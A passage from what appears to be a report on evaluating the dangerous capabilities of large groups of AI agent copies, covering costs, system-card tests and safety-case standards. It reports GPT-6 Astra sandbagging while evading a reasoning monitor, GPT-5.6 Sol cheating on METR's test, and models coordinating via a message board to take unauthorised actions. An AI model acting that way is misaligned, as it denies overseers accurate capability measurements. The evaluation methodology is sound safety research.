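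Repeats are expensive even in tests of single agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 per run. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000.

An example budget can combine these costs. Suppose a trial uses 1,000 copies for 48 hours on one task, breaking into a network of 60 machines. The evaluator tests each of four designs with 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies, for a total of 85 copies per design, and then runs the best design five times at full size. The evaluator also does one full-size run with isolated copies, each of which needs its own test network.

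| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4 designs × 85 copies × 48 hours × $7 | $114,000 |
| Full-size group | 5 runs × 1,000 copies × 48 hours × $7 | $1,680,000 |
| Isolated copies | 1,000 copies × 48 hours × $7 | $336,000 |
| Networks for the isolated copies | 1,000 × 60 machines × 48 hours × $0.10 | $288,000 |
| Review of 60 records from each full-size run | 6 × 60 × $300 | $108,000 |
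| Total | | about $2.5 million |

This covers only one task, and it leaves out staff costs and the comparison with one copy on the same token budget, which would take more than five years. A test of the kind needed for extrapolation, with 256 copies on 400 tasks, would cost about $700,000 if each copy spent an hour on each task, and about $34 million if each spent 48 hours.

### How soon will this be cheap?

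Prices are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. The fall is faster when a score is new, at a rate of 75-fold per year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. If a million-dollar run followed one of these rates throughout, its cost would fall as follows:

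| Fall per year | Time to $100,000 | Time to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | 6 months | 13 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4.7-fold | 18 months | 36 months |

The top row overstates the fall in cost over the longer period because the fall slows down. At the average rate, the cost of the Navier–Stokes run would drop from $6.5 million to $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two.

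There are good reasons to doubt that the cost of long group runs will fall in the same way. Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science questions and games such as chess, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. Rates also differ between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. There is no reason to expect human review, test networks or staff time to get cheaper at anything like these rates.

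Much of the fall in price comes from newer models that reach an old score more cheaply, and the original configuration may not get cheaper. An attacker still benefits, because he can use any model that gets the result. An evaluator who waits two years for a cheaper test would be testing a different model, long after people had started using the one in question. Evaluators therefore keep paying the prices of the newest models, and they give those models harder tasks and larger budgets. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen while the price of a given performance has fallen, and these choices help explain why.

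### Ways to save, and what each one loses

Replacing the full-size runs with smaller pilots saves the most. Groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies together use 85 copies per task, about a twelfth of what a group of 1,024 needs. But extrapolating from small groups is uncertain and can miss a threshold that only a larger group would cross. An evaluator who has results from 1,000 isolated copies can also draw random subsets of them to find out how 10 or 100 would have done, which avoids further runs and loses almost no information.

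Running the workers on a cheaper model saves nearly as much. If they use 90% of the tokens and their model costs a fifth as much, the bill falls by 72%. But the test then measures a mixture of models. A success still counts, since the stronger model could presumably have done at least as well. A failure is poor evidence that copies of the strong model would fail, because the weaker workers may have caused it. Cursor's results come from a task where a good planner can turn most of the difficulty into clear instructions, whereas finding an unknown flaw in a network may need the strong model's skill in every worker. Cheap workers are therefore best for debugging the scaffold before the real runs.

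A discount on the same model avoids this problem. OpenAI's Batch and Flex services offer Astra at half price but reply more slowly. That works for isolated copies answering single questions, but agents with a 48-hour limit would complete fewer steps. The evaluator would have to extend the limit, and the trial would no longer measure what a group can do in 48 hours.

Stopping unpromising runs early can save money. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Agents in the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files much more often. But a low score halfway through is a bad reason to stop, because some of Cursor's swarms spent hours building foundations and scored poorly until a late jump. A better rule would stop a run for visible waste, such as the accelerating conflicts in Cursor's old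 swarm. The evaluator should set the rule in advance and let a random sample of the runs that meet it continue, to estimate how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Stopping after the first success is safer if the only question is whether the group can do the task, because one confirmed success answers it. With a true success rate of 30%, an evaluator who stops at the first success would need 2.8 runs on average instead of five. The evaluator pays for all five only when the group keeps failing, but those repeated failures are the evidence needed to argue that the group can't do the task.

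Testing fewer designs in the pilots saves little. In the budget above, dropping two of the four designs would save $57,000 out of $2.5 million and might discard the best one. It makes more sense to pilot several and cut the list before the full-size runs, where each extra design costs at least $336,000. Spending more on a complicated design also does not guarantee a better score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports a web-browsing test in which one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

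Using fewer tasks has cut the cost of testing models on simple question sets 100- to 200-fold while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agents, it has cut costs only 2- to 3.5-fold. The usual method keeps tasks that agents solve between 30% and 70% of the time, because those separate good agents from bad ones. This method is wrong for testing large groups, which need tasks that a single copy almost never solves.

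Finally, evaluators can use large runs that somebody has already paid for. Carlini designed the compiler project as a capability benchmark and tried it on several generations of Claude. Opus 4.5 could not build a compiler that handled large real programs, but a team of Opus 4.6 agents built one that could compile the Linux kernel. The records also show that, while working on the kernel, all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes until Carlini found a way to divide the problem.

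Such runs cost an evaluator little beyond review. A success in one counts as much as a success in a planned test, but a failure counts for much less. Companies rarely publish failed runs, people often step in to help, and there is usually no comparison with a smaller group of copies. Developers could learn more from their own large projects by deciding beforehand what to record and by running a small group on the same job. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* also recommends sharing full records in a common format so that testers do not pay for the same run twice. Records of dangerous tasks may contain working attacks, so only a few trusted testers could share them.

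### Who could pay?

The largest developers can easily afford such tests. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. The $2.5 million trial would cost about half an hour of that spending, and 59 repeats of the full-size run would cost less than five hours of it. The main burdens on a developer are probably staffing and delay. Running the 59 repeats one after another would take almost four months, and running them all at once would require 59,000 copies.

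Government institutes could plausibly afford one trial of this size for an important model, but paying list prices for many tasks and dozens of repeats would be much harder to justify for every release. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that safety institutes, academic groups and journalists are now limited by money before technical ability. An institute might get more from its budget by running small pilots on several models and saving full-size runs for the models whose results are still rising at 64 copies.

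Independent testers depend on developers for higher speed limits as well as money. METR and Redwood Research could do their $400,000 analysis because OpenAI gave them the credits and raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The highest limit OpenAI lists for Astra is 40 million. The Navier–Stokes copies wrote about 25 million tokens a minute on average, not counting the tokens they read, so an ordinary customer probably could not have repeated that run even with the money.

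Free credits give the developer some control over how much testing happens. A fixed allowance, agreed before anyone sees results, would reduce that control. Alternatively, the developer could pay for and operate the full-size runs while an outside group chooses the tasks, keeps some of them secret until the final run and picks which records to read. At $300 each, 100 records would cost the outside group about $30,000. The group would still have to trust the developer to hand over complete records.

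## How far do present safety tests go beyond a single agent?

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tested whether the model could break into real software using up to 64 subagents, which are copies that a main agent creates and directs. That is still far fewer than hundreds of copies. Many other tests of recent models used a few separate attempts, and some published accounts do not give the number of copies.

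Developers describe such tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table draws on two OpenAI system cards, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and on the launch announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026). It also draws on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities.

| Test | Copies | How they worked | Token budget |
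|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search for flaws in real software | Not stated | Many parallel lines of investigation | High, but no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, SEC-Bench Pro | 4, and also 16 | A main agent directing subagents | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, attacks on a browser and an operating system | Up to 64 subagents | A main agent directing subagents | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 4 | Separate attempts | Total use reported |
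| GPT-6 Astra, Irregular's FrontierCyber | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's The Last Ones | Not stated | Ten attempts | Not stated |

"Not stated" means only that the published account gives no figure. The testers may well have used several copies or set a precise budget.

### GPT-5.6 and its Ultra setting

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July with a setting called Ultra, which runs four agents by default. OpenAI's developer guide describes a design in which a primary agent directs the others. Developers can build similar set-ups through OpenAI's API.

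OpenAI never mentions Ultra in the GPT-5.6 card. The card's closest thing to a group test is VulnLMP, in which the model searches widely used software for unknown flaws and tries to turn them into working attacks. The scaffold can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, and some runs lasted several days. Sol found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack, and OpenAI counted this failure as evidence that the model fell short of the company's highest level of cyber risk.

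According to OpenAI, Sol was held back by its judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into a controlled attack. More copies could help with the first problem, because a group that can follow every lead doesn't have to choose well among them. They would probably help less with turning a crash into an attack, unless single copies occasionally get it right. OpenAI doesn't say how many copies it used, so outsiders can't tell how close the test came to following every lead. The tested setup may have been far stronger than anything an Ultra customer would run, or not much stronger.

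The launch announcement gives an Ultra score for only one of the four cybersecurity tests it lists. That test, SEC-Bench Pro, measures whether a model can find flaws in the software that runs programs inside web pages. A single agent scored 71.2% and Ultra scored 74.3%. The benchmark contains 183 flaws, so Ultra found about six more, which could be luck if each score comes from one pass through the tasks. Ultra also used more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much teamwork alone helps.

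Developers can also report a score without naming the configuration that produced it. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with 92.2% on BrowseComp. The results table shows that this was the Ultra score, and that Sol as a single agent scored 90.4%.

### The test with up to 64 subagents

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra using the standard version of its coding agent Codex at the Ultra setting. This setup is much closer to what a customer could run than special research software, although the card doesn't state whether customers can also start 64 subagents. Moonshot's Agent Swarm already offers up to 300.

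Astra received a goal, the target's source code, common research tools and access to the web. Human experts supervised it for safety and checked its results, but OpenAI did not allow them to share ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in an operating system and use it to gain unauthorized privileges.

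These successes show that Astra can do such things, but they don't show that it needed the subagents, because OpenAI reports no single-agent run on the same targets. The card also omits how many subagents Astra started, how many tokens they used and how many runs OpenAI tried. If all 64 worked throughout the 41 hours on the browser, they used about 2,600 copy-hours, which would cost around $18,000 at $7 per copy-hour. A run with 1,000 copies for 48 hours would be about 18 times as large.

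Irregular came to a more reassuring conclusion about the same model. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its Elite challenges, the most difficult ones. Astra did get its own code running in a common browser, but only with the sandbox switched off. The sandbox stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, and Astra got past it in OpenAI's test.

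Subagents may not be the reason for this difference, because the tests differed in other ways too. OpenAI gave Astra access to the web, while Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. The two may also have used different browsers and meant different things by "hardened". Irregular doesn't report the number of agents or the token budget, so readers can't tell from the published accounts how much each factor contributed. Still, anyone who concluded from Irregular's result alone that Astra could not fully compromise a protected browser would have been wrong.

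### Several attempts without teamwork

Some of OpenAI's tests measure what several isolated copies can do. SRE-Bench asks a model to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and OpenAI reports the best of four attempts. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI rightly counts the tokens from all four attempts.

ExploitBench goes a little further by combining credit across attempts. It gives the model five attempts at turning each of 41 known browser flaws into an attack, and awards partial credit for 16 intermediate abilities. If one attempt reads protected memory and another changes it, the model gets credit for both. The score can therefore be higher than any single copy earned, but it can also be lower than a cooperating group would earn, because the copy that could read memory could not help the one that could change it.

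OpenAI combines attempts differently in one biology test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. For GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model than Astra, OpenAI reports that the consensus of 32 attempts was right 79.2% of the time. Voting makes sense here because lucky guesses would make the best of 32 attempts meaningless.

The challenges that Astra failed in these tests are the best place to look for what more copies could add. It failed 12 of the 22 in Sandbox Bench, a test of breaking out of restricted software, and 140 of the 226 in Irregular's FrontierCyber. Rerunning the failed challenges with 4, 16 and 64 subagents would be an easy first step towards testing larger groups. The published accounts don't mention such reruns.

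One other test in the Astra card concerns groups, but it measures willingness to join one. The model comes across a message board that other agents seem to be using, much as agents did in the July incident. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate in 84% and took a specified unauthorised action in 52%. Astra tried to communicate in 27% and never took the action. This is encouraging for evaluators who need copies to stay isolated. It is little evidence of what Astra could do in a group, because a user who wants the copies to cooperate can tell them to.

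### How time and token budgets change the results

Giving one agent more time can raise its score more than adding a few agents does. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with six hours, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. The gain from Ultra on SEC-Bench Pro was 3.1 points. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but the figures suggest that a short test of a group could easily miss more than a long test of one agent.

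The token budget can even change which model looks more dangerous. GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym when both used a similar number of output tokens. But GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol kept going and reached 30.3% with far more tokens. A model that stops early also leaves tokens that could be used to run more copies. OpenAI doesn't report how GPT-6 Sol would do if several copies together used as many tokens as one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol.

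The 30.3% is also lower than the 33.7% that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. By September, OpenAI had switched to an updated, fully offline version of the benchmark and replaced the time limits with a token limit. Either change could explain the drop, as could chance.

AISI's work shows that a model's token budget can determine whether it finishes AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones. OpenAI's summary of AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol reports that Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, but it omits the token limit. Readers therefore can't tell whether the failed attempts ran out of tokens or got stuck, and more copies would help differently in each case.

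### When would more copies change AISI's conclusions?

GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten attempts at Doing Life, another of AISI's simulated networks, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. After ten failures, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 26%. If the true rate were 5%, 100 isolated copies would have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. Copies that shared notes might do better still, since some attempts came so close to finishing. Such a result is a strong reason to run more copies before concluding that a model can't do the task.

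Results from newer models give less reason for such doubts on the same kind of test. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the testers built without deliberately planting a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke in on all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

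On this network, extra copies of either Astra model could now add little except speed. It is still unknown whether they would add more for GPT-5.6 Sol, and running isolated copies would be a fairly cheap way to investigate. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $50,000, plus the cost of 1,000 test networks. Failed attempts usually cost more than fast successes, so the total would probably be several times higher. AISI would also need to correct a set-up error that Thesis9 says gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

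### How much can outside testers do before a release?

Outside testers often have only a few weeks, and the model can change while they work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timetable. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

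A full trial with 1,000 copies would barely fit into those 18 days. Five 48-hour runs, one after another, take ten days, which would leave eight for pilots, tuning and reviewing transcripts. Updated versions of the model arrived on 6 November, so evaluators would also have had to decide whether earlier runs still counted. SecureBio reports that the variants it tested shared the same underlying model and differed in their safeguards, so capability results might have carried over. Evaluators can save time by building the tasks and scaffold on an older model, then using the weeks of access only for runs on the new one.

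Time also limits simpler tests. AISI could not finish its agent-based tests of how easily monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and it notes that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis. In a hands-on test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model could coordinate subagents while planning and carrying out a long scientific task. OpenAI doesn't state in its summary how many subagents there were or whether one agent could have done the same work.

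METR's standard test measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on this test that METR did not consider the result a robust measure of its abilities. METR therefore relied on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared, and judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

### Can ordinary work inside a company replace a test?

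Developers already use large numbers of agents in their own research, so they could measure what those agents achieve instead of staging a trial. According to OpenAI's figures from July, the tokens used by its internal agents increased about 22-fold over six months, and the share of research computing used to run coding models increased 100-fold.

OpenAI points out that these figures don't by themselves measure research progress. They are also weak evidence of what groups of copies can do together. Token use could rise 22-fold because each task has more agents, because runs last longer, or because more employees use agents. Some tokens may have produced nothing useful. An evaluator would need to know how many agents worked on each job, whether they succeeded, and how often a person stepped in.

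Real work nevertheless has some advantages over a staged test. Employees want results, so they have reason to improve a group's tools and instructions over months, which few evaluators can do. Models may also behave more naturally when nobody is testing them. When OpenAI simulated about 50,000 internal coding tasks, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.83% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original work. The original work came from several models, so the difference isn't entirely due to the simulation.

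Astra can underperform on purpose and hide it. When researchers told it to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model hiding its abilities at work would have to perform poorly for months in front of people who depend on it. That seems harder than failing a test, though a model could still hold back only on rare, dangerous tasks.

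The biggest limitation is that ordinary work rarely includes the tasks that safety cases are about. An AI company's employees don't ask agents to design a biological weapon or break into a stranger's network. If a thousand agents speed up the company's research, that is direct evidence about automating AI research but much weaker evidence about an attack, where copies may need different skills and can't ask a colleague for help. Defensive security work is closer to an attack, because agents that search the company's own software for flaws do part of what an attacker would do.

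Evidence from internal use also comes too late for some decisions, because a company can only collect it after letting employees use the model. Records of that use could inform a later public release, but they can't show that it was safe to start using the model internally. OpenAI now requires a round of alignment tests and a period of restricted use before an Astra model becomes widely available inside the company.

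Some tests use realistic work under controlled conditions. OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real faults from past research projects. Each fault took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 32 of them. Because the problems stay the same and the answers are known, an evaluator could give them to one agent, 64 isolated agents and 64 agents that communicate. A company could run a similar test on new work by randomly assigning each job to one agent or to a group with the same total budget.

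## When is the tested configuration strong enough for a safety case?

An inability argument has five steps. The developer names a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, and chooses tasks that stand for it, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Evaluators then make the strongest feasible attempt at those tasks. The attempt fails, or succeeds too rarely to cause concern. Finally, the developer shows a margin between the measured result and the level at which the harm would become plausible.

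The number of copies matters most in the third step, because even if the test tasks are realistic, a thousand copies may succeed at tasks that ten copies failed.

### Where the claim about configuration belongs

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out these steps for hacking. They divide the overall risk into scenarios, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. As a proxy for this harm, they use hacking challenges in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. The model crosses the danger threshold if it raises the person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They advise developers to test the easiest harmful scenarios first, because a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder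 ones.

The template also needs a supporting claim that the test brought out the model's full ability. That claim could be false if the testers did not try hard enough or the model underperformed on purpose. The testers' effort includes the number of copies, the orchestration design and the token budget, along with prompts, tools and fine-tuning. This part of the argument is several levels below the main claim, so a reader can easily miss it.

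*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to support the claim that the tested configuration is strong enough. Testers can bring performance close to the model's ceiling, or they can know how to extrapolate to that ceiling from what they measured. For a claim about a thousand copies, this means either running a thousand copies or having good reason to trust a projection from smaller groups.

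Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, but it left the configuration vague. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the case covered only the model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

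### What does the guidance on elicitation ask for?

METR, formerly ARC Evals, published guidelines in 2024 that it does not appear to have replaced. Under them, evaluators improve the model's set-up on one group of tasks, then measure the model's performance on another. They also sort its failures into spurious and real ones. Spurious failures include a scaffold cutting off part of the instructions, or the model giving up with most of its budget unused. Evaluators must correct these even in the final test, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. Real failures include faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Evaluators try to fix these during development but count any that remain against the model.

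Under METR's guidance, evaluators may stop improving the configuration once they have fixed all spurious failures and dealt with the five most important causes of the rest, even if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally a second team tests this by trying to beat those results. METR called its advice informed guesswork because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

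These rules transfer fairly well to groups. If a planner leaves a necessary file out of a worker's assignment, the failure is spurious and the evaluator should rerun the task. If hundreds of copies adopt the same mistaken theory, the failure may be real, but the evaluator should try a design in which the copies share less with each other before concluding that it is.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission lets developers of the most advanced models rely on the code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

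The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the computing power available during a test, the rate limits, the scaffold and the tools. The elicitation must at least match what the attackers in their risk scenarios could achieve, and it must also match the model's expected use. Expected use includes products that other companies have built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. Moonshot already sells groups of up to 300 agents, so a developer with a comparable model would probably have to test a group of about that size, even if it sells only single agents.

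The Code sets no minimum number of copies, but it lists parallelisation as a possible source of risk and requires developers to give evaluators enough computing power for parallel and repeated runs. Reported practice has been more modest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of adapted computing, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in weapons-related tests.

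### Five possible standards

Existing guidance permits at least five standards of "strong enough". To compare them, suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 copies of its new model at once and wants to show that nobody could use the model to break into well-defended networks. At $7 per copy-hour, a 48-hour run with all 10,000 copies costs about $3.4 million.

### The best publicly known design

The laboratory could use the best published orchestration design. Outsiders can check whether it did, because they can read the same papers. Many attackers will also copy a published design rather than invent one. Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators watch leaderboards, code repositories and research papers for new methods.

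However, some people have good reasons to keep their best methods secret. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest setting the danger threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would not become dangerous with a hidden improvement. This protects against moderate improvements, but a threshold that allowed for every possible secret method would fail almost any useful model. Published designs can also suit older models better than the one under test.

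Under this standard, a laboratory with 10,000 copies cannot test only a team of four agents, because that is no longer the best publicly known practice. OpenAI has published an outline of how it organised 10,000 copies for the Navier–Stokes problem, but the outline leaves out many details that the laboratory would have to work out for itself. The standard is therefore most useful as a minimum, because a test weaker than the published state of the art cannot support a claim about what a determined attacker could do.

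### The likely attacker's budget

A test could give the copies as much computing power as the likely attacker could buy. This ties the result to a specific risk. It also accounts for attackers who can use money to make up for a lack of skill. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, without requiring particular technical skill from the person running the model.

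The Code describes one attacker with a budget, a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Developers use this description to decide how well to protect a model's weights from theft, not to plan capability tests, but it is a useful example. If the group spent the equivalent of $1 million on copies at $7 per copy-hour, it could run 10,000 copies for 14 hours or 1,000 copies for six days.

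Those budgets are large enough for serious work. AISI found, according to The Decoder, that an agent uses millions of tokens on tasks that take a human expert an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. $1 million would buy about 1.4 trillion tokens at the 72 cents per million that Cursor paid for one of its swarms.

This standard's weakness is that nobody knows the attacker's budget. A government can spend far more than €1 million, and a criminal can use stolen accounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 50% for justifying its elicitation, partly because the developer had not linked its methods to what attackers might do. A developer can reduce the guesswork by reporting results for a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Readers can then see which attackers the conclusion covers.

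The laboratory could also limit how many copies each customer can run. That may be a good safeguard, but the argument would then depend on the limit working and would no longer be a pure inability argument. Customer limits also don't address risks inside the laboratory. If the safety case covers a misaligned model that misuses the laboratory's own computers, the relevant number is all 10,000 copies.

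### The developer's own largest run

Another rule would require a developer to test for danger with at least as many copies as it has used for its own work. A company that runs 10,000 copies to solve a mathematical problem would struggle to explain why ten are enough for a safety test. An auditor could check compliance by finding the largest run in the company's records, and few attackers could afford to run more copies than that.

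A test of a large group can still be weak. The Avalon company repaired less software with up to eight hires than with up to two, and 10,000 badly organised copies could do worse than 100 well-organised ones. The rule would also reward a company for keeping its runs small. To avoid this, the rule could require the best result at any size up to a maximum based on the computers the company has rather than on its past runs.

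Repeated tests at this size become too expensive. Bringing the upper limit on the success rate down to 5% would take 59 failures in a row, which would cost almost $200 million for a single task. The laboratory could more realistically make one or two runs at full size and use them to check a projection from smaller groups.

### A search that has stopped finding gains

None of the standards so far requires a good orchestration design for the model under test. Evaluators could therefore keep improving the design until further work stops helping. Goemans and colleagues take this approach to prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and would ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

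McFadyen and colleagues offer a numerical test for a plateau. They compare the score at the full token budget, y(B), with the score at half of it:

rate of gain = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The growth rate is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and growth counts as weak if the rate is below one point. For example, if the score rises from 30% to 31% when the token budget doubles, the rate is 1/0.301, or 3.3 points, so the curve is still rising. By this rule, all ten models tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

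McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test set-up can cause a plateau before the model reaches its limit. On several of their benchmarks, most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving similar answers, and a different set-up might have pushed it towards new ideas. More tokens do not always help, though. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but much larger token budgets barely raised its score.

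Small gains are also hard to detect. If two designs each solve about 30% of tasks, distinguishing a one-point difference from chance takes about 16,000 equally hard tasks per design, and a five-point difference takes about 650. A search for better designs may therefore seem to have stopped improving only because the test has too few tasks to show its progress.

Writing down a stopping rule before the search begins would help. The laboratory could have several teams develop designs with 64 copies and stop when ten new designs in a row, from at least two teams, fail to add five points. It should then test the leading designs with 1,000 and 10,000 copies, because the best design for 64 may not suit a larger group.

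### A measured result plus a safety margin

Under the last standard, evaluators take their best result, add an allowance for improvements they may have missed, and check whether the total is still below the danger threshold. The Code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and improvements after the assessment.

Past experience is a better basis for the margin than the developer's own choice, because a developer that wants to release its model could choose a small one. Balesni and colleagues suggest using the history of elicitation to estimate how far performance might rise, and the Code mentions the accuracy of earlier assessments. If later teams improved on the original scores of five older models by 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points, a margin of two points would be hard to defend, though five models are too few to show that ten points is enough.

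The laboratory can collect this evidence itself. It could retest teams of a model it tested a year ago, using today's orchestration methods, and measure how much higher they score. The improvement may be larger for models that are better at teamwork, so the laboratory should include recent models too.

This is the best of the five standards because it has evaluators report what they measured and state their remaining doubt. They still need the other four to make the measurement serious. The attacker's budget can set the size of the group, and published designs can set the minimum quality. Evaluators can then search for a better design and check the projection with a very large run.

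### What if a better design exists?

No finite search can rule out a better design. If 20 designs drawn at random from those a search can produce all fail, up to 14% of the designs it can produce could still succeed. This is the same calculation as for 20 failed runs. An attacker who searches differently might find even better designs.

A safety margin helps if designs improve gradually, but much less if a new design removes the one obstacle that had stopped every group, such as copies failing to combine information that several of them hold. Milestone scores can help set the margin in such cases. A group that completes nine of ten necessary steps needs a larger margin than one that fails at the first, even if both have a success rate of zero.

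Comparing the results of independent teams can show roughly how much a search has missed. Suppose one team finds 12 changes that improve the score and another finds 10, with six on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's ten, so it probably found about 60% of all such changes, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. If only two changes were on both lists, the same calculation would suggest a total of 60, with 40 still undiscovered. These estimates are probably too low, because teams that read the same papers tend to find the same changes and miss the same ones.

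The second team should therefore develop its designs before it sees the first team's work. Barrett and colleagues give similar advice to safety case reviewers, to keep them from adopting the developer's assumptions. Their own review took six people about one day a week for three months, so a developer that wants an independent attempt before release has to plan for it early.

An expiry date makes the claim easier to defend, because the developer only has to show that nobody is likely to find and use a better design before the case expires, not that no better design exists. Past rates of improvement are relevant evidence for that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety-critical industries already maintain a safety case until the system goes out of use.

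The Code requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. Normally, they must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's case needed a clearer account of how long it would remain valid and what evidence would overturn it.

### A hypothetical case with numbers

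Suppose the laboratory wants to argue that an attacker could not use its model to break into the control network of a power grid. It builds 400 simulated networks that are easier to attack than a real grid operator's. Experts judge from trials with human teams that any group able to attack the real network would solve at least 40% of the simulated ones within 12 hours. The laboratory sets 40% as the danger threshold before it tests the model.

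After a search by two independent teams, it runs the best design with 1, 10 and 100 copies:

| Copies | Networks solved | Cost of testing all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1%) | $34,000 |
| 10 | 12 (3%) | $336,000 |
| 100 | 24 (6%) | $3.4 million |
| 1,000 | not run | $34 million |

The laboratory then fits a constant-gain curve and an S-shaped curve to these results. The constant-gain curve predicts that 1,000 copies would solve about 8% of the networks, with a 95% interval of 5% to 12%. The S-shaped curve predicts 13%, with an interval of 7% to 25%. Both curves fit the results reasonably well, so the combined range is 5% to 25%.

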